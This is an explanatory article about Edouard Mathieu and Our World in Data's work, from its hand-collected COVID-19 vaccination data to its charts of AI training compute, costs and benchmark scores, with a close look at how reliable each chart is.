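# Edouard Mathieu and Our World in Data's charts of AI compute, costs and capabilities

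## Who is Edouard Mathieu, and how did he come to chart AI?

Our World in Data (OWID) is a free online publication of charts and articles on large global problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. Max Roser, now a professor at the University of Oxford, launched it in 2014 and built it in his spare time with a few part-time colleagues. Edouard Mathieu, its Head of Data and Research, manages the researchers, writers and data scientists who produce the articles and charts. He is also the first of four authors listed on its page about artificial intelligence (AI), which charts how much computing, data and money go into AI models and how the models score on tests.

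Oxford researchers supply OWID's scientific content, and a British charity, Global Change Data Lab, owns the website and its software. Our World in Data (2026) lets anyone reuse its own charts, articles and data with credit, unless it states otherwise, but most of the underlying numbers come from other institutions. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data* (2022), Mathieu described his data team's daily work as importing a file, cleaning it, harmonising the country names, checking the units, dividing by population, exporting another file and drawing a chart. He never runs a machine learning model himself, and he warned applicants who were excited about machine learning that they would be disappointed.

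### From marketing to data

Mathieu entered Sciences Po, a Paris university for the social sciences, in 2008, intending to become an international reporter. He stayed for a master's in marketing because its digital specialisation looked like the closest option to computer science, but it turned out not to be. The CV on his website lists a year running social media for the French Greens and three years as a social media analyst at La Netscouade. He told Hear This Idea that the part of marketing he enjoyed was when a client wanted a report in a spreadsheet.

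Around 2014, universities were putting their courses online for free, and Mathieu spent his evenings and weekends taking dozens of them. The courses led to a job in public health data at Oxford, though open-minded interviewers and a CV that was selective in what it emphasized also helped. He now advises people to build a portfolio of small analyses instead. He worked at Oxford as a data analyst and data scientist from 2015 to 2018, then moved to a consultancy, Neoxia. He also describes himself as quite involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Concern about AI was familiar in the movement well before most of the public had heard of it.

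When COVID-19 arrived, Mathieu wrote to Roser and offered to help. Roser put him on testing data, and for a few months Mathieu did two jobs at once.

### Counting the pandemic by hand

OWID had eight people at the start of 2020 and updated most charts once a year. Its charting software could not handle daily data, as Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao recall in *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (2024). For cases and deaths, the team could use the figures Johns Hopkins University was compiling and add a seven-day average. But a case count means little unless you know how many people a country is testing, and nobody had a global dataset of tests. Two colleagues, Joe Hasell and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, started one in March 2020, and Mathieu joined that month to run it. Some countries counted people tested, others counted swabs, and some added antibody tests to PCR tests.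 The dataset eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories.

Late that year, the team asked international health institutions whether any planned to count vaccinations worldwide. None did, and Mathieu persuaded his colleagues to do it.

This meant going through the websites of some 200 countries almost every day and writing down a number. At first there was often no file to download. A few days into the French campaign, the health minister tweeted that 2,000 people had received a dose. The tweet was the only evidence for the figure, so it was entered into the dataset by hand with a link to the tweet. Some health ministries published on Facebook, which Mathieu guesses was probably because their own sites would have crashed. Others put the number inside an image, in a language he couldn't read, so he held his phone up to the screen with Google Translate running to check he was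 copying the right cell.

The team automated data collection one country at a time. If a government published a CSV file (a table saved as plain text), a script could fetch it each morning. If it published only a dashboard, the team wrote a script that loaded the page in a fake browser and read the number from a known spot on the screen. The script broke whenever a developer moved the number. Every morning the collection crashed for several countries, and the repairs took a couple of hours.

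*A global database of COVID-19 vaccinations* (Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the team collected data: manual entry, daily scripts, and, for a few countries such as Canada, independent trackers that the team checked against official sources. Software looked for negative totals, dates out of sequence and abrupt jumps. Where a country skipped days, the team assumed the same number of doses on each missing day and then averaged over seven days, so a smooth curve for such a country is partly assumed. By 7 April 2021 the dataset covered 169 countries and 710 million doses, and it later grew to 210 countries and territories. Mathieu led the study and collected the data, and his colleague Hannah Ritchie wrote the manuscript.

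These checks can show whether OWID copied the official figure correctly, but not whether that figure is right, as the paper acknowledges. Evasive replies led Mathieu to suspect that a few governments were presenting rough estimates as exact counts, though he thought this meant errors of a few percentage points rather than invented campaigns.

For months no other worldwide count of vaccinations existed. The World Health Organization (WHO) used the dataset for its own dashboard, and so did the *New York Times*, the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. Our World in Data (2021) reported that it was cited thousands of times every week. This gave the small team some leverage. When a government asked the team to add its numbers, Mathieu could agree but ask it to put them in a spreadsheet and name the vaccines. A few countries invited the team to meetings about how to publish their data,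 but most did not. The gaps in the data mattered because several EU countries were using both one-dose and two-dose vaccines, and nobody could tell from a count of first doses alone who had finished the course. The team spent weeks asking for better breakdowns.

Mathieu thinks OWID's vaccination data changed policy, mostly by letting people compare countries. After four days France had vaccinated 80 people while Germany had vaccinated several thousand, and he believes the resulting mockery sped up the French campaign. That is plausible, but it is hard to credit OWID for it, since French newspapers could have found the German figures themselves. In a more direct example, he says Hungary would allow a vaccine once the world had used a million doses of it, and that officials relied on OWID's numbers to decide when that had happened.

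### What governments should publish

Mathieu made his complaints public during the pandemic in a *Nature* column, *Commit to transparent COVID data* (2022). He described governments that reported official statistics as low-resolution images on Facebook, and others, including China and Iran, that had provided no files at all.

The fuller version is a 2024 article in *The Lancet Public Health* by nine members of the OWID team. Herre, Rodés-Guirao and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for government agencies to publish data*, list Mathieu third. In the summary given in Our World in Data's *Key lessons from our work on the COVID-19 pandemic*, an agency should:

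- collect the data that is relevant
- make it comparable
- document it clearly
- share it frequently and promptly
- keep it at a stable location
- choose a reusable format
- license others to reuse it

On the mornings described above, a stable location and a reusable format would have made the fake browser unnecessary, and comparable data would have settled whether the figures counted people or swabs.

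The team calls the seven practices straightforward and inexpensive. That is probably true of the technical side, but Mathieu's account suggests that incentives are the harder problem. A ministerial adviser has more reason to build a dashboard to show the minister than to publish a CSV file, which most people would consider unfinished work. OWID may have made this slightly worse. Mathieu admitted to Hear This Idea that governments had less reason to agree on a standard once they knew his team would collect the numbers regardless.

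### The AI page

Mathieu joined Our World in Data (OWID) as Head of Data and, according to the organization, became Head of Data and Research in 2023. He appears to still hold that post. The Oxford Martin School's *Edouard Mathieu* profile gives the same title, and in early December 2026 the school's record of the vaccination paper by Mathieu and colleagues still listed a Head of Data and Research at OWID among its authors.

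By October 2022, with COVID-19 work receding, Mathieu was thinking most about how to introduce AI to readers who knew OWID for poverty and climate. The site had already published several charts using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, Mathieu said OWID had launched one topic page (a page that gathers its work on a subject), 5 articles and 29 charts, all in late 2022. However, on OWID's *Artificial Intelligence* page, two of the early articles are dated December 2022 and three are dated February and March 2023. Either OWID redated some of them or the launch took longer than he remembered.

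Readership reached six figures, and Mathieu was relieved that nobody objected to the new subject. He mainly regretted that the work came out just before interest in ChatGPT and GPT-4 surged, so it needed an update almost at once. According to Our World in Data's announcement, Charlie Giattino, Mathieu, Veronika Samborska and Roser updated it on 21 September 2023, adding 23 charts and a set of "key insights", OWID's name for the short overviews on its topic pages. OWID calls these additions charts and uses "data explorer" for tools such as its COVID-19 Data Explorer, in which the reader switches between many measures and countries in one interface.

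It is easy to credit Our World in Data's AI work to the wrong person. Roser wrote the essays that argue a case, including *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) and *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022), as well as the article on when experts expect human-level AI. The publication list on Mathieu's website, which runs to October 2025, has only one AI entry, the topic page. Each AI chart's standard citation is to that whole page, so it lists Mathieu first and doesn't show who made the chart. For instance, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* shows Microsoft figures from 2026 but still cites "Mathieu, Giattino, Samborska, and Roser (2023)".

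During the pandemic, Mathieu's team gathered the vaccination numbers itself and knew the source of each one, even when it was a single tweet. For AI, OWID has returned to its usual practice of republishing other people's data, so its charts of computing power can be no more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates.

### The terms on the charts

An AI model of the kind on these charts is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The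 similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these steps performed per second. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, has done 10²¹ FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Every model gets the same set, so one chart can show how scores change over time.

Many of the AI charts use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is C = C₀ × gᵗ. Taking logarithms gives log C = log C₀ + t × log g, a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, one trained with 10¹⁸ would sit at a millionth of the height and look like zero. The logarithmic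 axis makes both visible, but a reader who misses the labels will see a gentle, steady climb even though the quantity is multiplying.

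## What do the charts of compute, data and cost show, and how reliable are they?

Our World in Data once charted training compute and training data separately, but has since merged them into one chart, *Notable AI models*. Each dot is a model, and the reader chooses whether its height shows compute, parameters or the amount of training data. To judge how reliable a dot's value is, a reader has to trace it back to Epoch AI.

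### From a model's release to a dot

Every week Epoch AI runs an automated web search for newly released models, and its staff add others they come across. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, major models should generally enter the database within two weeks of release. Epoch copies the training compute figure if the developer has published one. Otherwise it tries to estimate the figure and labels the record by how uncertain the estimate is. The database now covers more than 3,700 models, going back to the 1950s.

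OWID's chart includes only models that Epoch counts as notable. A model qualifies if it beat the best earlier results, drew a large number of citations, passed a million monthly users, was historically important, or cost more than a million dollars to train. Small, obscure models are therefore mostly absent.

OWID last downloaded the data on 26 November 2026. It labels a model's compute "Reported by the developer" if Epoch lists "Reported" among its methods for that model. It labels every other figure "Estimated by Epoch AI", including a few for which Epoch has not recorded a method. The chart's two colours don't distinguish careful calculations from guesses, but they are an improvement on the April 2026 version, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026), which sorted the models by field and mentioned only "some uncertainty"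 in the estimates.

The documentation is also inconsistent. The page labels the data "Last updated March 12, 2025", but OWID retrieved it twenty months later. OWID also defines training compute as pretraining (the long first stage) plus fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model), whereas Epoch's guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column. If a developer uses a lot of compute for fine-tuning, including or excluding it could change the model's position on the chart.

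### How Epoch AI estimates compute

When a developer gives no total but does describe the model and its data, Epoch prefers to count the operations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies roughly every parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so four more. Hence the usual shortcut:

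compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data several times, the result is multiplied by the number of passes.

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that it had trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists 3.14 × 10²³, so the shortcut is off by less than one percent.

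The shortcut is not always this close. Epoch AI's *Estimation* goes layer by layer through the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind most language models since, and gets 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, with about 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, over a third too high. Nearly all of the gap comes from the embedding layers, tables in which the computer looks up each token without multiplying anything. Without their 62 million parameters, the shortcut gives 6.7 × 10¹⁸. Similarly, "mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only those.

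Epoch's other main method estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI wrote that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can do at most 125 × 10¹² operations a second in the number format that Epoch assumes OpenAI used. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so Epoch assumes 30% of the maximum. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50%, the top of the usual range, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. If Epoch knows only what the training cost, it first works out how much chip time the money would have bought.

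As a last resort, Epoch infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute behind the other model's score. This assumes that the model's developer gets about as much performance from each operation as the developers of the known models did. A developer with better methods would get a higher score from the same compute, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores.

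Epoch gives records labeled "Confident" a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, in either direction. The factor is 10 for "Likely" records and 31 for "Speculative" ones. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and data), so a model's compute can be better known than its label suggests. GPT-4 is one of Epoch's examples of a speculative estimate, because its compute figure is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

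### What has grown, and how fast

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to a September 2025 calculation by Epoch AI. It has grown faster for frontier language models, the ones with the most compute at any given time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives their growth as 5-fold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90% range of 4- to 6-fold a year. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

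The clearest account of growth in parameters and data is Veronika Samborska's *Scaling up* (2025), published by Our World in Data. Mathieu was one of four colleagues who gave comments and ideas on it. Samborska found that since 2010 the number of parameters had doubled about every year and the amount of training data every nine to ten months. If the formula above is right, compute should grow at roughly the product of these two rates, which is nearly 5 times a year and close to Epoch's 4.4.

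The highest parameter count in Samborska's article is 1.6 trillion, for QMoE. QMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its compute.

The data chart needs the most care, because a "data point" means different things in different fields. The first dot is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 to learn its way through a maze. Its 40 data points are the walls it bumped into. For a language model, each data point is a token, and four tokens make about three English words. There's no sensible way to convert a wall, a photograph or a position in a game of Go into tokens, so the chart's upward slope since 1950 partly reflects a change of units. Language models can be compared with one another. Samborska gives 4 billion tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 and almost 13 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023, and training sets for large language models had tripled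 in size each year since 2010.

### What "cost" leaves out

OWID also had a chart of training costs, which used data from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The most recent models in the chart's data, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, came out in early 2025. OWID appears to have withdrawn the chart, since its old address now leads to Samborska's article.

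Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) counts the value that chips lose during the training run, not their full purchase price. If training a model uses up a tenth of a chip's value, the chart counts a tenth of the chip's price. It also includes electricity, cooling and power distribution. As its title indicates, it excludes staff costs, and it leaves out experiments before the final training run.

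The cost figures leave out staff, which is a large omission. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs separately for a few models and found that chips and staff were the two biggest expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini. Leaving out experiments may be an even larger omission. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent on compute for research and development.

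The 2024 study found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch's current figure is 3.5. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and cost by 3.5, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. That is roughly consistent with Epoch's estimate that chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

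Growth of 3.5 times a year fits less well with the most expensive runs on record. The writer Dror Poleg charts the record cost of a training run, using Epoch's estimates up to July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised it about 65-fold. The likelier explanation is that the chart omits the biggest recent runs because nobody outside the companies can estimate their cost. A less likely one is that GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time.

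Developers sometimes disclose training costs. In March 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its model Sonnet 3.7 had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Figures for whole-company spending are easier to find, and far larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably goes on serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of each model.

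### How much a factor of 30 matters

In December 2026, OWID published *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article about the weakness of its own chart. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) warn that the estimated dots can be off by a factor of 30 or more. How much this matters depends on what one wants to read off the chart.

Each gridline on their chart marks a thousandfold step, so a dot that is wrong by a factor of 30 sits about half a gridline too high or too low. That error equals about 2.1 years of growth at the current rate for frontier language models, which is fivefold a year, or 2.3 years at the older rate of 4.4 times a year.

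The vertical axis runs from about a thousand FLOP for Theseus to more than 10²⁶. An error of half a gridline barely affects a rise of 23 powers of ten, and the errors largely cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. The warning also overstates the uncertainty of most estimates, since the factor of 30 applies to the speculative ones.

Errors would matter more if they were all in the same direction. Epoch estimates that frontier compute has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. If the early estimates were right but every recent one were 30 times too high, the actual growth would be about 330-fold, or roughly 2.7 times a year instead of 5. Compute would still be growing fast, but a forecast based on the higher rate would be badly wrong within a few years.

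Comparisons between two recent models are much less reliable. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP has a 90% range from about 3 × 10²³, GPT-3's level, to about 3 × 10²⁶, not far below Grok 4's. If one model's speculative estimate is three times another's, there is only about a 65% chance that the first model really used more compute, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis. With two confident estimates, the chance would be about 87%.

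All of this applies only to models that appear on the chart. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that about half are missing because researchers can't make even a rough estimate. The missing ones are mostly frontier models. None of the leading models she lists has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has any estimate. This is a worse problem than the error bars. Readers can allow for an error of a factor of 30, but they can't tell from the chart where the missing models would go, and those models belong in the top right-hand corner, where most readers look first.

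### Should companies have to publish their compute?

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue that they should, mainly because AI progress has two sources with different limits, compute and what they call know-how. Know-how means better algorithms and better ways of getting performance out of the same chips. Compute depends on a few chip factories, on power plants and grid connections that take years to build, and on governments that can restrict exports or refuse planning permission. If compute has driven most of the recent progress, those limits could slow AI down. Know-how has no such bottleneck, so if it has driven most of the progress, capabilities could keep jumping and leave governments little time to react.

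They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered whether output was growing because people worked longer hours or because machines let each worker produce more. Growth from longer hours had to end, since a day has only 24 hours. To make the same distinction for AI, one needs to know how much compute went into each model as well as its test scores.

They also think the request is easy to meet, because the companies already have the numbers. Ritchie adds that the companies need them for regulators. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier asked for much the same thing, as a voluntary norm among researchers. Voluntary norms have not worked well so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training compute and training data are among the topics companies disclose least about, and it considers market forces unlikely to improve disclosure on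 many of these topics.

The companies' reason for secrecy is competition. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that trade secrets are also why Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators can publish. The worry has some basis for compute, because anyone can look up a model's test scores, and a rival who also knew the compute could work out how efficient the developer's methods are, though not what they are. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want the public to be able to see that same efficiency, so any disclosure that served their purpose would also put the most efficient companies at some disadvantage.

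At least one company now thinks some disclosure is worthwhile. On 4 December 2026, three days before the OWID article, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he also said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He conceded that disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The same day, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text and remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data".

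McCandlish's statement is evidence that know-how matters, since some of this year's frontier models apparently took less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. It also suggests that outside estimates can all err in the same direction, at least for one company. But it gives only an upper limit for "most" models and no figure for any particular one, so OWID can't plot it. Vladimir Nesov noted in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest Claude models could still be above that limit.

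Full disclosure of compute would require rules for counting it. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's post, predicted that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and Epoch's guide notes that some sources count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, while Epoch counts them as two. A regulator could fix this with a definition. It is harder to separate compute from know-how, because frontier companies learn which ideas work by running many experiments, which also need chips. If final training runs are as small a share of research compute as Epoch found, a company could publish the training compute of every model it releases and still leave out most of the compute that went into its know-how.

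## What does the chart of AI test scores against human performance measure?

OWID's chart of AI test scores shows what computing power, data and money produce. Each skill has a line that rises from −100 towards zero, the level of human performance, and some lines go above it.

### From five skills to twelve

Max Roser introduced the chart in his history of AI, which Our World in Data published in December 2022. Mathieu was one of seven colleagues who commented on drafts and helped with the visualisations. That version had five lines, for handwriting recognition, speech recognition, image recognition, reading comprehension and language understanding. When the World Economic Forum (2022) republished the article that month, the heading above the chart described AI's language and image recognition as "now comparable to those of humans". The heading on Our World in Data's site now describes these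 capabilities only as having "developed very rapidly", which is easier to defend.

The current version, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), has twelve lines. The new ones include general knowledge, maths, code and "complex reasoning". The page lists Lucas Rodés-Guirao and Mathieu as the chart's managers, which ties Mathieu to it more directly than the standard citation does but doesn't show who chose the labels.

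The chart's data come from *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by Douwe Kiela and three colleagues on the blog of their company, Contextual AI. The post updates a figure from their 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform for tests that change as models improve. They drew the original figure to argue that fixed tests stop being useful too quickly. Scientists and journalists then used it to show how fast AI was improving, as OWID does. The lines could mean that AI reached human ability in one area after another, or that one test after another turned out to be too easy.

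The chart is out of date. As of 3 December 2026, its data ended in 2023 and had last been updated on 2 April 2024, although Our World in Data still listed the chart for yearly updates in August 2026. It expects to make the next update on 3 January 2027.

### How a test score becomes a height on the chart

For each test, Kiela and colleagues took the best model result in the paper that introduced the test and set it at −1. They set the human score at 0. OWID multiplies everything by 100:

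height = 100 × (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The line for general knowledge uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reported 48.9% for their best model, UnifiedQA, and put expert performance at 89.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 86.4%. GPT-4's height on the chart is therefore 100 × (86.4 − 89.8) / (89.8 − 48.9), or about −8.

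The bottom of the scale doesn't mean zero ability. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25%, which would be −158 on the scale, and GPT-3's 43.9% would be −112.

The scale's upper limit is a bigger problem. A model that answered every MMLU question correctly would reach only 100 × (100 − 89.8) / 40.9, or about +25, which is a quarter as far above the human level as the first model was below it. The line can't go higher however good models become, so the chart can show that AI has overtaken people on a test, but not by how much.

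The slopes of the lines are also hard to compare. One percentage point on MMLU moves the line by 2.4 units, but on a test where the first model scored 85% and people 90%, it would move the line by 20. Roser adds in a note that the apparent speed of progress depends partly on when researchers began testing. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, the line for that skill would have climbed more slowly.

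### Who the humans are

The 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate of how experts would do, not a score anyone achieved. Many of the test's questions come from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of people at the 95th percentile of those exams, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they lacked such scores, they made an "educated guess". According to Roser's article, a line above zero on the chart means that AI scored more points than the humans who did the same test. That can't be right for MMLU if its zero is the expert estimate.

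Hendrycks and colleagues did test some people, crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who scored 34.5%. With that as the human score, the starting model is already 14.4 points above human level, so the formula puts it at +100 instead of −100, and GPT-4 at +360. The same GPT-4 answers can therefore count as slightly worse than human or far better, depending on which people set the human score. Experts are the more sensible choice for questions on law and medicine, but a reader who sees only "human performance" can't tell that someone chose this comparison.

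The group used as the human baseline also differs from test to test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected the published human scores for many benchmarks. The 95.6% for HellaSwag, a common-sense test, is the score from a majority vote of five crowdworkers. The 96.8% for the maths test GSM8K comes from annotators who had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a qualifying exam. If the chart uses these published figures, its zero line represents the majority vote of crowdworkers on one test, screened graduates on another and hypothetical experts on a third.

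### Labels broader than the tests

Few OWID readers would know what HellaSwag is, so OWID gave each benchmark a plain name and published its reason for each. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday event. Hendrycks and colleagues write that tests of this kind assess abilities "that almost every child has". OWID calls HellaSwag "predictive reasoning" because the test is about predicting how a situation continues, but a reader could easily take that name to mean forecasting.

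The label "math problem-solving" is more misleading, because the test behind it, GSM8K, consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 92% of them right but scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a competition for school students, which put it roughly between the 6th and 12th percentile of entrants. The label "code generation" has a similar problem. GPT-4 solved 67% of the short Python tasks in HumanEval, the test behind that line, but only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Someone who read the two labels literally in 2023 would have greatly overestimated GPT-4's ability in math and programming.

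Models have become much better at both since then, but the labels were too broad when OWID chose them. A narrower label such as "grade-school maths problems" would have been as clear as "math problem-solving". OWID's name for MMLU, "general knowledge tests", is the best of the twelve because readers can see from it that the line is about tests.

### Why a high score can mean little

A benchmark is saturated once models score so high that it's no longer useful for comparing them. According to Kiela and colleagues, GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was saturated within a year, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. By 2023 they considered HellaSwag basically solved. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on it, 0.3 points below the crowdworkers' vote, and even a perfect model would have scored less than five points higher than GPT-4.

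Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2020 that GLUE, SuperGLUE and several common-sense tests must have left out something important, because models scored close to human level on them but were plainly worse than people at understanding language in general. Their argument is a good reason not to take a line crossing zero on the chart as proof of human-level ability in the skill its label names.

Newer tests have the same problem. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) warned that its estimates, historically uncertain by a factor of about two either way, were becoming less certain for the strongest models because its tasks were starting to saturate. To keep up, Epoch AI started tracking nine more benchmarks in June and had added another 13 by July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

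Scores can also be too high because of contamination, when test material ends up in a model's training data. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set, which contains similar problems but not the test questions. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had got into the training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out of its results. OWID's "complex reasoning" line uses a hard subset of BIG-bench.

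Test designers now try to prevent this by keeping questions secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so outsiders have to trust that it doesn't train on them. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier from OpenAI, which should make it possible to check whether OpenAI trained on the others.

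Even an accurate score on a new test may not predict how well a model does at work. METR's tasks resemble a job much more than multiple-choice questions do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 110 minutes, and that the length of task models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire, not an experienced colleague, could do in two hours. The kind of task matters even more. METR found that models could handle mathematics tasks about as long as the software tasks, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer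 by looking at the screen.

The old chart is still a good record of how quickly tests became too easy for AI, which is why Kiela and colleagues first drew it. AI took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a few years on most of the later tests. That difference is too large for Roser's caveat about starting dates to explain fully. The chart also shows that by 2023 AI had come close to human scores or passed them on nearly all the standard tests of the time, a fact people still sometimes dispute.

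### Mathieu's wish for a combined measure

Two months before Roser's article came out, Mathieu told Hear This Idea that single benchmarks weren't enough. ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, was hard to explain to people who knew nothing about AI and gave them only a very partial answer. He wanted a measure that combined everything, including images, speech, video, games and the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation), and showed how the best models were doing over time and how close they were to something complete. He called this "almost impossible" but thought getting closer to it would be useful.

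One of his ideas was a yearly competition in which each model would have to pass the Turing test, play several games and pass a high school maths exam, though he noted that its results would come late. The other was a grid of 16 small charts, one for each game, showing AI overtaking people, perhaps without labels on the vertical axes. The twelve-line chart is closer to the grid, since it shows many skills side by side and readers have to combine them themselves.

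The Epoch Capabilities Index does combine them. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind paid for. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks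 they were tested on.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both using WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by setting its difficulty D to 0 and its slope α to 1. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, which implies a WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁶), or 83%. OpenAI reported 87.5%, so the fit is decent but not exact. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get about 93%. The two models differ by only ten points on this easy test, but on a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-4 would get 26% and GPT-5 50%. The index avoids the ceiling in OWID's chart because harder tests can still distinguish between models after an easier one saturates, and the scale has no maximum.

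Globaia, which charts the index on its website, explains that the public version uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the distance between models is meaningful, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's task lengths show a similar acceleration later that year, but of 40% instead of 90%. The acceleration seems fairly well established, but its size depends on the measure used.

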